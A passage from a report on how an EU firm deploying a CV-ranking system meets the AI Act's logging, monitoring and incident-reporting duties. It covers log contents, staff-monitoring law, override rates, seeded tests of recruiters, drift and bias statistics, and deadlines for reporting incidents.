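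MASAI is the best evidence for the other side, because it shows that a well-designed division of work can outperform an established human procedure. It does not prove synergy, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the software alone. It also does not refute Green, who asked for evidence before adoption, because the Swedish researchers supplied that evidence. They checked safety after the first 80,033 women, before they had the results for cancers missed at screening, and followed participants for two years.

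For hiring, Green's doubts are currently better supported. People did not reliably correct a biased system in either experiment, and providers who advertise human review as a safeguard have little published evidence that it works. They could gather some without waiting for a law by repeating the Joint Research Centre's comparison of people deciding alone, with a fair system and with a biased one, using real CVs in their own interface. A fourth group could judge candidates before seeing their rank, which would show whether judging independently first helps recruiters as it has helped people elsewhere.

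## Recording daily use and who may look at the records

To learn whether its own recruiters catch mistakes, the firm needs records of what the package proposed and how the recruiters responded. The package automatically keeps *logs* of inputs, outputs and other events. *Usage records* show how staff work with AI tools, including their accounts, prompts, uploaded files and the features they use. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems but does not require usage records, which data protection and labour law restrict. A log that shows how long a recruiter spent on a file is subject to both the logging requirement and these restrictions.

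### What the Act requires of logs

*Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor it in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The provider of a CV ranker has no such list, so it could decide not to record what recruiters do.

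Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* reproduces the corresponding duty for providers. Both duties cover only logs "under their control", a phrase neither article explains.

If the firm ran the package on its own servers, it would plainly control the logs. If the package runs in the provider's cloud and the firm can see only the last 30 days of logs on a screen, the provider controls the logs and must keep them. Whether the firm controls them too is open to argument. The GDPR makes control harder for the firm to deny, because the provider normally processes applicants' data on the firm's instructions. The firm will also struggle to deny control if it can download the logs or choose how long the provider stores them. If it can do neither, it may have no logs that it must keep, but it would also have no evidence of its own when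 an applicant complains.

The contract can settle most of this. It should set how long the provider keeps the logs, allow the firm to export them every month in a readable format, and require the provider to give the firm a copy when the subscription ends. Without that copy, a firm that changes supplier in June could lose the records of everyone it rejected in May.

Default settings can also keep records for too short a time. *Control 3.1*, a guide to the audit log for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, explains that Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days unless the customer sets a longer period. Six calendar months have 181 to 184 days, so the default falls one to four days short. This matters only if the assistant counts as high-risk and the firm relies on this log. The setting is easy to change, but nobody can recover the missing records afterwards.

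The firm must keep its records for at least six months. If it keeps them only that long, at 2,400 applications a month it would always hold the rankings of about 14,400, which may be too few for an auditor who visits once a year. But data protection law bars the firm from keeping applicants' details longer than it needs them, and Article 26(6) lets that law set a different period. A reasonable compromise is to remove names after six months and keep the rest until the yearly audit.

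### Two draft standards on logging

Two standards should eventually give providers more detailed instructions. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical specification and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, groups the triggers for a log entry into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. In the recruitment package, these could be a request to rank an applicant, a warning that a CV looks unlike those the model was trained on, and a recruiter's override. An entry can contain the time, source, event type code, data and severity. People can also add entries by hand, so a recruiter could note why she moved an applicant up the ranking. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by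 a German engineering association, adds user IDs where privacy permits. The provider also has to justify in its documentation which events it logs and which it leaves out.

The European draft counts something that should have happened but did not as an event. If a rejection letter is sent before anyone has opened the file, the missing review could therefore be logged, and that entry would be more useful to the firm than many entries about normal operation. The draft also requires logs to be kept long enough for people to identify any irreversible harm and trace its cause, and a lost job opportunity may well count as such a harm.

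The draft defines *traceability* more narrowly than a deployer might hope. The logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A provider could meet that definition with logs that show nothing about the recruiter's work, although a separate clause covers events that help deployers monitor the system.

Neither text was final in the latest records. Smith reported on 5 June 2026 that the international standard had just become a final draft, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft. The European draft went to DIN and the other national standards bodies for enquiry on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027. That would leave providers six months before the high-risk rules start.

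### What a log can prove

The package ranked the strong applicant 2,000th because it misread a date. If the provider had followed the drafts and also logged the recruiters' actions, the entries for that applicant might look like this.

| Time | Source | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2026, 09:14:07 | Ranker, version 4.2.1 | Ranking | Application 118204; experience 0 years; score 31; place 2,000 of 2,400; rejection proposed; no warning |
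| 4 December 2026, 10:02:11 | Recruiter 07 | File opened | Application 118204 |
| 4 December 2026, 10:02:49 | Recruiter 07 | Rejection confirmed | Application 118204; no comment |
| 4 December 2026, 10:03:00 | E-mail module | Letter sent | Application 118204 |

An auditor can learn a lot from these four lines but cannot use them to answer several of the questions that matter most to the applicant.

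| Question | Answer from the log | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which version ranked her, and when? | Version 4.2.1, on 3 December | Nothing |
| What did the package take her experience to be? | 0 years | Nothing |
| Was that right? | Unknown | The original CV |
| Did a recruiter open the file? | Yes, for 38 seconds | Nothing |
| Did the recruiter read it? | Unknown | A written reason that refers to the CV, or an interview |
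| Could the recruiter have reversed the rejection? | Unknown | Her access rights that day and the time she had |
| Does the package disadvantage older applicants? | Unknown | Many entries, with the applicants' ages |

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, explains why some of these gaps remain no matter how many entries the system logs. He writes about AI agents, but the argument also applies to a ranker. A record can settle a yes-or-no question about particular events only if some procedure, applied to the record alone, gives the true answer in every case the question covers. Suppose one recruiter can reverse any rejection, while another would get an error message if she tried. Both confirm after 38 seconds, and the package logs identical entries for them. Any procedure gives the same answer for identical records, so the log cannot show whether a person was able to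 intervene.

Janssen concludes that a record needs two features before it can support a legal finding. It must assign events to legally relevant categories, for instance by marking whether "file opened" means the start of a review or a click on the way to the next file. It must also contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as whether the recruiter had authority at that moment and how long she had to use it. The firm could get both by asking the provider to log each recruiter's override rights and when the letter is due to leave. In the example, the letter left eleven seconds after the click, so she had almost no time to change her mind.

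Janssen considers these features necessary but not sufficient, because someone can still fill a well-designed record with false or incomplete entries. Tamper protection shows only that nobody changed an entry later. The criterion also leaves out fairness and discrimination, which are patterns across many cases.

Part of the argument is true by definition, because Janssen assumes a "bare" log that lacks the relevant information. He accepts that the criterion would be trivial if real systems' logs already contained that information. He plans to test this by giving three panels of experts the same cases with increasingly detailed records and comparing how many questions each panel answers correctly, but he has reported no results. Meanwhile, the firm can run a small version of the test itself by trying to answer the questions in the table for five old rejections.

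More detailed entries would still not show whether the recruiter read the CV, since the software cannot detect reading. The package could record scrolling and mouse movements, but a recruiter can scroll without reading, and the firm would be monitoring her closely. The firm would learn more, with less intrusion, by asking her for a one-line reason for a random tenth of the rejections.

### What administrators see of staff use

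Most of the firm's 400 employees never open the recruitment package but may use an office assistant every day. Administrators of such assistants can often see more than employees expect.

The least detailed reports count how often employees use the AI. Google's *Review Gemini usage in your organization* describes a report that classes each employee's use over the past 28 days as zero, low (up to four uses), medium (five or more) or high (at least 20 uses and among the top tenth of users). Google suggests using it to find enthusiasts who can share tips and people who might need training. Microsoft's report on Copilot Chat lists each user's number of prompts and active days. It hides names by default, but according to Microsoft's instructions, a global administrator can reveal them by clearing one checkbox.

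Event logs are more detailed. Microsoft records who used Copilot, when and in which program, which files Copilot opened to produce its answer, and any confidentiality labels on those files. Each entry identifies the messages by number but omits their text. Google's logs show the action, the program and the feature, such as "help me write" (Google, 2025). In September, Google extended logging to its notebook tool, and those logs include users' identities and IP addresses (*Introducing comprehensive audit logs for Gemini Notebook in the Workspace Admin console*, 2026).

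Administrators can often get the text as well. Google lets them search employees' prompts and Gemini's responses by user and date, and export the conversations (Google, 2025). According to Android Authority, employees can delete chats and start temporary ones by default, but administrators can prevent both. OpenAI gives the owners of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace access to time-stamped conversations and uploaded files. Microsoft's compliance tool requires a separate viewer role to read prompts, which even global administrators lack by default, and the newer version keeps this restriction. An administrator who can assign roles might still take on this one, so the firm should have someone else check a list of role changes.

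Access to these records is sensitive because people tell an assistant things they would not tell a manager. An employee who asks how to word a request for leave after a miscarriage has put health data into a company record.

### Finding misuse and keeping confidential data out

The firm has forbidden staff to rank applicants with the office assistant, and the firm can look for breaches without reading anyone's prompts. If a recruiter asks the assistant to compare forty CVs from the recruitment folder, the event log lists forty files. An alert for more than ten CVs in one request would catch this, but not if the recruiter pasted the text of the CVs into the prompt.

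To catch a recruiter who breaks a ban on ranking applicants with AI, the firm would have to scan the prompts themselves, and most of the prompts flagged would probably be innocent. Suppose 400 employees each write ten prompts a day, two of the 4,000 break the rule, and the scan flags both along with 1% of the others. Someone then has to read about 42 prompts a day, 40 of them written by people who did nothing wrong. For this ban, it makes more sense to scan only the recruiters' prompts, or to ask the recruiters every few months how they shortlist.

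Software can also intervene before confidential data leave the firm. Microsoft's tools recognise sensitive information, such as card numbers, when someone pastes it into an AI website in the browser. They can record the event, warn the user, or block the paste, with or without an option to override. They can also stop Copilot from processing documents with particular confidentiality labels. Several of the ready-made policies start in an audit or test mode, so a firm that switches them on without changing the mode may believe they are blocking activity that they are only recording.

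Such filters detect card numbers well but are much worse at detecting an unannounced price rise described in ordinary sentences. They also depend on company-managed devices, so they can't stop someone from photographing the screen with a private phone. Another of Microsoft's ready-made policies uses risky prompts to help calculate a risk level for each user. The firm doesn't need these risk levels to protect its price list, and using them in appraisals could make the tool high-risk.

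### Legal limits on watching staff

Prompts and event logs about identifiable employees are personal data under the GDPR. The firm needs a legal basis for processing them, normally its legitimate interests rather than consent, because employees can rarely refuse freely. It must tell staff what it collects, collect no more than the purpose requires, and delete the data when it is no longer needed for that purpose. It may not collect logs for security and then use them to rank employees by diligence. If it monitors staff systematically, it must usually carry out a data protection impact assessment first.

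The leading European judgment on workplace monitoring, *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, predates AI assistants, but its reasoning would also apply to prompts. A Romanian company read an engineer's messages on a work chat account, including private ones to his fiancée and brother, and dismissed him for using the account privately. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights held that the Romanian courts had not properly protected his privacy. They should have examined whether the company had told him beforehand how far the monitoring went, what reasons it had for reading the messages, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A ban on private use was not enough to justify reading everything.

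Data protection authorities have fined employers both for collecting too much data and for keeping it too long. In December 2024 the French authority fined a property company €40,000, partly for software that took screenshots of employees' computers and counted any period of three to fifteen minutes without a keystroke or mouse movement as idle time. In 2025 the Italian authority fined the Lombardy region €50,000 over its records of employees' internet and e-mail use. The region had kept browsing logs for twelve months and data about e-mails, such as senders and times, for 90 days. Under the authority's guidance, the normal limit for such e-mail data is 21 days.

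These periods are much shorter than the AI Act's six months, but the Act's minimum covers only logs that a high-risk system generates. The firm can't cite it to justify keeping prompts for six months from an assistant that is not high-risk.

A works council agreement can make monitoring easier to defend, but it can't lower the GDPR's standard, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in December 2024. The case concerned a German employer that had tested cloud personnel software with staff data and transferred more of it than the works agreement allowed. In 2025, Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200. Every employee whose data went into such a test could ask for the same amount.

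In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT in the browser through their own private accounts. The court's reason was that the employer could not see what employees typed and so could not monitor them. A business account would keep the firm's confidential data safer, but the administrators' logs will normally give a German works council a say, so the ruling creates an awkward incentive to leave staff on private accounts.

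Applicants also have an interest in the logs. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of a Finnish bank employee, also a customer of the bank, who wanted to know who had looked at his customer data. He was entitled to learn when and why the bank had consulted the data, but not the names of staff acting on its instructions, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights. A rejected applicant could probably use the same right to learn from the log that someone had her file open for 38 seconds.

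### How staff respond to bans and monitoring

An employer could avoid most of these records by banning AI tools. Samsung banned them on company devices in 2023, after staff had put internal source code into ChatGPT. There is little evidence on whether employees obey such bans. In a 2024 survey of 6,000 office workers for Software AG, 46% said they would keep using their AI tools even if their employer banned them. The survey was done for a software vendor and recorded only what people said they would do, but the result fits the finding by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues that many employees hide their use of AI.

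The best natural experiment on how people respond to a ban is Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Meanwhile, the use of tools for bypassing such blocks rose in Italy. A national block differs from an employer's rule because nobody could lose a job for evading the block. But an employer who sees AI traffic disappear from the office network after a ban has equally little reason to conclude that people have stopped using AI.

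There is much more research on monitoring, most of it from before AI assistants. Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 workers. Electronic monitoring had practically no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a small one with stress (0.11). Workers had better attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively. These are averages over very different jobs, so monitoring could still help in some workplaces. But employers have little evidence that usage dashboards make people work better.

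Monitoring can also make people less honest. In an experiment by Thiel and colleagues (2023), participants who knew they were being monitored were more likely to cheat on a task than those who were not monitored. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less responsible for their own conduct when they are under surveillance. The effect was weaker when people thought they were being treated fairly. This is a concern when the firm monitors its overseers, because their work depends on judgement that logs cannot check.

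### Keeping useful records without reading everything

The firm wants complete records because it can't know in advance which applicant will complain, while its employees want it to keep as little as possible. No arrangement satisfies both, but much of the conflict disappears once the firm decides separately for each record who may open it and how long to keep it.

| Record | Who may look | When | Kept for |
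|---|---|---|---|
| Package log | Overseers and internal auditor | Whenever their work requires it | 12 months, without applicants' names after six |
| Assistant use, as totals for groups of ten or more | Managers | Monthly | 12 months |
| Assistant event log with names | IT security | After an alert | 90 days |
| Text of prompts | Two named people together, after consulting the data protection officer | On a written, specific suspicion | 30 days |

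These retention periods are suggestions, and a works council may want shorter ones. If the assistant turned out to be high-risk, the firm would have to keep the system's own logs for six months. A pending lawsuit may also require it to keep particular records longer. If the firm keeps prompts for only thirty days, it will be unable to prove some misuse, but that seems better than storing six months of questions from 400 people.

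Reporting only totals protects most of the staff but not the two overseers. If they check equal numbers of files and average 60 seconds per file, the one who knows that she takes 40 can work out that her colleague takes 80. Replacing their names with codes fails for the same reason. The firm can protect them with a rule that it may examine their times to see whether they have enough hours, but not to appraise them. That rule belongs in the works agreement or, where there is no works council, in their letters of appointment.

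Everyone else needs a short policy. Many policies ask staff to use AI "responsibly", which is no help to someone with a customer complaint to translate by noon. The firm's could say:

- Use the office assistant with your work account. If you need another AI tool, ask IT, which will answer within five working days.
- Do not use the assistant to rank applicants or appraise colleagues.
- You may enter ordinary letters, notes and drafts. Do not enter passwords, health data or anything labelled confidential.
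- Check names, figures and quotations before you send a text to anyone outside the firm.
- We record who uses the assistant, when and with which files, for 90 days. We keep prompts for 30 days, and two named people may read yours only together and on a written suspicion. They will tell you afterwards.
- If you paste in something you should not have, tell IT the same day. You will not be disciplined for an honest mistake that you report.

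The promise to answer within five days may do more than the prohibitions to keep employees off private accounts, because an employee who waits two months for an answer will use one in the meantime. Before publishing the policy, the firm could show it to three people from different departments and ask whether they may paste in a customer's complaint that mentions an illness. If they disagree, the third rule needs an example.

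## Detecting faults over time and acting on them

Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires the firm to monitor the recruitment package in use, but the firm cannot inspect the ranking model. It sees only the applications that go in, the scores that come out, and what recruiters and applicants do next. It can still find many faults this way if it knows which ones each figure can reveal.

### What a deployer can see from outside

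| What the firm can record | What a change may mean | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Number, language and length of applications | The files no longer resemble those in the provider's tests | Whether the package ranks them wrongly |
| Scores and the share rejected | An update, a changed setting or different applicants | Which of these is the cause |
| Overrides | Recruiters trust the package more or less than before | Whether they are right |
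| Complaints | A fault that applicants have noticed | Faults that applicants cannot see |
| Careful second readings of a sample | Wrong rejections have become more or less common | Rare faults |
| Performance of the people hired | High scorers do better or worse than before | How rejected applicants would have done |

Because the firm never learns how rejected applicants would have performed in the job, it cannot calculate the package's error rate from outcomes. It could instead have two experienced recruiters read a rejected applicant's whole file without seeing the rank, and count the rejection as wrong if both would have reversed it. This method will miss any bias that both recruiters share with the package.

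Ready-made lists of checks more often cover whether safeguards exist than whether they work. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into practical checks. It distinguishes controls, which cover processes and documents, from tests, which measure behaviour. It classifies drift detection as a test, but all seven of its checks on human agency and oversight are controls. An auditor who used only those seven could confirm that a recruiter can override the ranking, but would not learn whether she notices when she should override it. The paper does not present its list as exhaustive, so a firm can add its own tests.

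### Why the override rate misleads

The easiest figure to collect is the *override rate*, the share of outputs that reviewers change. If recruiters reverse 36 of the month's 1,800 rejections, the rate is 2%. The firm would see this rate if the package erred in 2% of cases and the recruiters caught every mistake, but also if it erred in 10% and they caught one in five.

Let *e* be the share of rejections that are wrong, *H* the share of wrong rejections that recruiters override, and *F* the share of right ones that they override. Then

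override rate = *e* × *H* + (1 − *e*) × *F*

The firm knows only the left side, and many combinations of the three unknowns produce 2%.

| Package and recruiters | Wrong rejections overridden | Right rejections overridden | Wrong rejections that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs in 2% of cases; recruiters catch everything | 36 of 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Errs in 10% of cases; recruiters catch one in five | 36 of 180 | 0 | 144 |
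| Errs in 10% of cases; recruiters override at random | 4 of 180 | 32 of 1,620 | 176 |

A target for overrides would make matters worse, since recruiters could meet it by reversing the decisions on any 36 files. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating. If overrides fall from 36 to 9 in the month after an update, the ranking may have improved or the recruiters may have stopped reading the files, and the firm needs other evidence to find out which.

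### Planting known mistakes

A *seeded test* measures how many mistakes reviewers catch. The firm slips wrong outputs into their normal work and counts how many they correct. Airports test baggage screeners in the same way. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags, then shows the screener whether she spotted them.

For the recruitment package, a test could run like this:

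1. The internal auditor prepares 50 invented applications that deserve an interview, and two experienced recruiters who are not overseers confirm that they do.
2. The auditor plants one realistic fault in each package output, such as a misread date or an overlooked qualification.
3. The IT manager adds one to the overseers' queue every working day for ten weeks, so that the planted cases make up only about one in 90 rejections and do not make the overseers unusually suspicious.
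4. A hidden marker stops the package from sending letters for these cases or counting them in the ranking of real applicants.
5. The auditor counts how many planted mistakes the overseers caught, and how many right rejections they questioned in the same weeks.

Suppose they catch 20 of the 50, or 40%. With so few cases, luck matters, so the auditor should also report a range. A standard formula for the 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

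[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share caught, *n* the number planted and *z* = 1.96. Here it gives about 28% to 54%. If 5% of the 2,400 monthly rankings are wrong and the overseers check them all, about 72 of the 120 errors pass unnoticed each month. Given the interval, the number could be anywhere from 55 to 87.

The firm may then give the overseers more time and run the test again. If they catch 27 of 50, the improvement of 14 percentage points could be luck, because the margin of error on the difference is about 19 points. With 200 planted mistakes, the range around 40% would narrow to between 33% and 47%, but if the firm planted one a day, the test would take most of a year. A small firm can use the test to discover that its oversight is poor, but not to measure modest improvements.

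The results also depend on which mistakes the auditor thinks of planting. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers got mock weapons or explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those testers knew the checkpoints' weaknesses, so the screeners probably missed ordinary smugglers less often. Conversely, an auditor who plants only obvious faults will get a result that is too reassuring.

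The firm should tell the overseers and any works council that it runs such tests, without giving the dates. It should use the results to change the screen, the workload or the training. If a missed case counts against a recruiter in her appraisal, she will look for planted files instead of reading real ones.

### Sampling real decisions

A seeded test measures the overseers. To measure the package, the firm has to draw real rejections at random and have someone read them carefully. Suppose the auditor arranges this for 150 of the 1,800 rejections and the readers find nothing wrong. This does not mean that the package made no mistakes. If a share *p* of all rejections were wrong, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is approximately

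3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 150 files the limit is 2%, so a sample with no errors is still compatible with about 36 wrong rejections that month. To lower the limit to 0.5%, or nine rejections, the firm would need to read 600 files and find no errors. At four minutes per file, this would take 40 hours, which is all the time the two overseers have in a month.

The rule assumes that the readers recognise every wrong rejection. If they recognise only 60%, a sample of 150 is equivalent to one of only 90, and the limit rises to 3.3%, or 60 rejections.

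Comparing what two independent readers find can show roughly how many faults both missed. Suppose each reads the same 300 files. One finds 12 wrong rejections, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second reader found half of the first reader's 12, so she probably found about half of all the wrong rejections. That suggests a total of 20, of which the two readers found 16 and missed four. The estimate is too low if both readers tend to overlook the same faults, which is likely when the misread data look plausible.

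### Drift in applications and scores

*Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs or performance compared with when the firm assessed it. A common measure is the *population stability index* (PSI), which banks developed for credit scoring. The firm divides the scores into bands and compares each band's share of applicants in a reference month (*r*) with its share now (*s*). It then adds up

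(*s* − *r*) × ln(*s* ÷ *r*)

over all the bands.

| Score band | Reference month | This month | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. A firm that followed this rule would ignore the result of about 0.06, although 720 applicants are now in the top band instead of 480. With 2,400 applicants in each month, chance alone would rarely produce a PSI above 0.005, so the change is probably not due to chance. But for a single vacancy with 60 applicants, chance alone would produce a PSI above 0.1 about one time in twenty. The firm should therefore set its own limits according to how many applicants it compares.

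The index also doesn't show why scores have changed. The applicants may be better, the firm may have advertised somewhere new, more people may be using AI to write their CVs, or the provider may have replaced the model. To check for a change in the model, the firm can run the same set of, say, 200 invented applications through the package every month. If their scores change, the software or its settings have changed. The difference lies in the applications if only real applicants' scores rise. The firm needs a test account for this, which it should ask for in the contract.

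A stable PSI does not mean that the package works well. If the package has misread French CVs since the first day, the reference month contains the same fault and the PSI stays near zero.

### Comparing groups of applicants

An average can also hide a fault that affects one group. Suppose 1,400 men and 1,000 women apply in a month, and the package puts forward 385 men and 215 women. The rates are 27.5% and 21.5%, so the women's rate is 0.78 times the men's. American regulators introduced a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. EU law sets no such threshold, but the ratio is a convenient signal. With this many applicants, a gap of that size would arise by chance only about once in a thousand months.

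Small groups need to be monitored for longer. If the package puts forward six of the 40 applicants aged over 60 in one month, compared with a quarter of everyone else, the ratio of the two rates is only 0.6. Yet chance would produce a gap that large about one month in seven. If the same rates persist for six months, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

A gap may have a legitimate cause, such as a required licence that fewer women hold. The firm should therefore compare applicants for the same vacancy, then check in its random sample whether wrong rejections are more common in one group. If women get fewer interviews but the careful readers find no more wrong rejections among women than among men, the problem may lie in the job requirements or in the readers' standards.

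The firm can compare applicants by sex and age under the ordinary rules of data protection law. Stricter rules apply to ethnic origin, health and other specially protected data. Under the new Article 4a, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a deployer may use such data to find bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, record why the processing was strictly necessary, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Other parties may not access the data, so the firm cannot simply send a file of applicants' ethnic origins to the provider for analysis.

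### What American hospitals and agencies do

Hospitals have for years used prediction models bought from vendors, for instance to identify patients likely to deteriorate. In a 2025 article in *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the company that made their patient-record software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had checked their accuracy on the hospital's own data, and only 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals that built their own models, had higher operating margins or belonged to a larger group were more likely to check.

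The US government's figures from the 2024 survey are higher. Of hospitals with predictive AI, 82% checked it for accuracy, 74% checked it for bias, and 79% evaluated or monitored it after introduction. Practice may have improved, but the two analyses may also differ in how they count hospitals that checked only some of their models. Both rely on hospitals' own reports, and neither shows how often a check led a hospital to change or switch off a model.

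Local checks matter because a supplier's figures may not hold elsewhere. The sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases came from Epic, the largest American supplier of patient-record software. Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and published the results in 2021. When they compared patients who developed sepsis with patients who did not, the model gave the higher score to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83% in its own documents. Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before they rely on it. The news site STAT reported that in 2022 Epic released a revised version with a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

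In 2024, Kamran and colleagues found another weakness in the original model. It looked accurate when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but did little better than chance before doctors ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A recruitment package could look accurate for a similar reason if the firm measured how often it agreed with recruiters who had already seen its ranking.

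In April 2020 the Michigan hospital switched off the sepsis model because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alarms. Wong and colleagues found in another study that sepsis alerts at 24 American hospitals rose by 43% in those weeks, although nobody had changed the software and the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The Michigan hospital could act quickly because it had a committee with the authority to deactivate clinical AI.

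US federal agencies also have monitoring duties. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, replaced its 2024 rules with memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum covers *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency that used the firm's package to screen applicants would very probably fall under it. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use and monitor them for declining performance, security problems and violations of privacy or civil rights. The monitoring must be able to detect changes in the system, its data and its setting.

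Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt these practices. They must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a written waiver. The 2024 rules required a human review at least once a year, but the new rules set no fixed interval. Neither the memorandum nor the AI Act sets an error rate at which organisations must act, so each organisation has to choose its own.

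### Deciding in advance when to stop

It is easier to agree on limits while nothing is wrong, because a head of personnel who first sees a bad figure in the middle of a hiring round has strong reasons to explain it away. The limits for the recruitment package could look like this.

| Signal | Investigate within a week | Suspend at once |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections in a random sample of 150 | 7 or more | 15 or more |
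| Fixed set of 200 applications | Any score changes without an announced update | More than 20 applications cross the cut-off |
| Seeded test | Overseers catch fewer than half | Overseers catch fewer than a fifth |
| Interview rates by sex or age | Ratio below 0.8 that chance is unlikely to explain | The firm traces the gap to the package |

Each limit is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults. If the package normally gets 2% of rejections wrong, a sample of 150 will contain seven or more wrong ones by chance in about 3% of months. If the true rate rises to 5%, the sample will reach seven in only about 62% of months, which gives the firm an 86% chance of noticing within two months. A lower limit would find the fault sooner but lead to more fruitless investigations, from which people learn to ignore the alarm.

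The firm can sometimes limit a suspension. If the fault affects only French CVs, recruiters can read those themselves while the package ranks the rest. If the provider can restore last month's version, the firm may only need to stop using the package for an afternoon. If nobody knows the cause, the overseer should suspend the package entirely.

Buscemi and colleagues include a *human fallback* among their checks, which transfers control to a person when the system fails. For the recruitment package, this takes about one full-time recruiter while the package is suspended. The firm could borrow trained staff from other departments, extend closing dates or pause less urgent vacancies. It should also practise the fallback for half a day each year, because a list of stand-ins soon goes out of date.

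Suspending the package protects only future applicants, so the firm must also deal with those already rejected. The log records which version ranked each application, so the firm can find everyone affected since the fault appeared and have a recruiter reassess them. The firm can invite the people it wrongly rejected if the vacancy is still open, or otherwise at least tell them and consider them for the next one. Before restarting the package, the head of personnel should check that it correctly handles the fixed set and new examples of the same fault.

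### Whom the firm has to tell

Article 26(5), which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, treats a suspected risk and a serious incident differently.

| | Suspected risk | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use according to the instructions may make the system present a risk | The firm has identified an incident or malfunction that led to a harm listed in the Act |
| Whom to tell | The provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority | First the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities |
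| How quickly | Without undue delay | Immediately |
| Suspension | Mandatory | Not mentioned, but an incident will usually also be a reason to suspect a risk |

Under the Act and the EU's product safety rules, a system presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or fundamental rights more than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. A fault that repeatedly disadvantages one group meets that test, but one misread date in 2,400 applications hardly does.

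The same fault can start as a suspected risk and turn out to be a serious incident. Suppose the auditor notices on a Monday that the package misreads an old-fashioned date format, used mainly by older applicants, and credits several of them with far too little experience. The firm now has reason to suspect a risk, so the overseer suspends the package and the head of personnel informs the provider and the authority. By Thursday, recruiters have reviewed three months of rejections and found 140 qualified applicants over 55 who missed out on an interview because of the error. That looks like age discrimination on a considerable scale, so the firm has to report the fault again, this time as a serious incident.

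The firm should make its first report before Thursday. It needs only a reason for concern to report a suspected risk, not proof that anyone has been harmed.

### What counts as a serious incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident includes any breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Read literally, this could cover a single discriminatory rejection. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) narrows it to breaches that significantly interfere with such rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a law firm's summary, concludes that one-off or minor violations are not reportable.

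The Commission has a sensible reason for this limit, since authorities that received every small complaint might overlook the important ones. But the words "large scale" are not in the Act, and a court could reject them. The draft also gives no number, so the firm cannot know whether 14 affected applicants, or 140, would be enough.

The duty to report still applies when a human makes a decision between the output and the harm. The Commission's draft includes indirect causes, such as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. But it excludes harm that results from users' "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors". A provider would have a weak argument that this exclusion covers a recruiter who approved a bad rejection in 40 seconds, because Article 14 warns of automation bias, which makes such an error foreseeable.

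### Deadlines for reporting

Article 73 sets deadlines for the provider to report incidents to the authority. These also apply to a deployer that cannot reach the provider. The deadlines run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*).

| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
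| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days |

These are upper limits. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the harm or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. If the facts are incomplete, it can send a first report and add the rest later.

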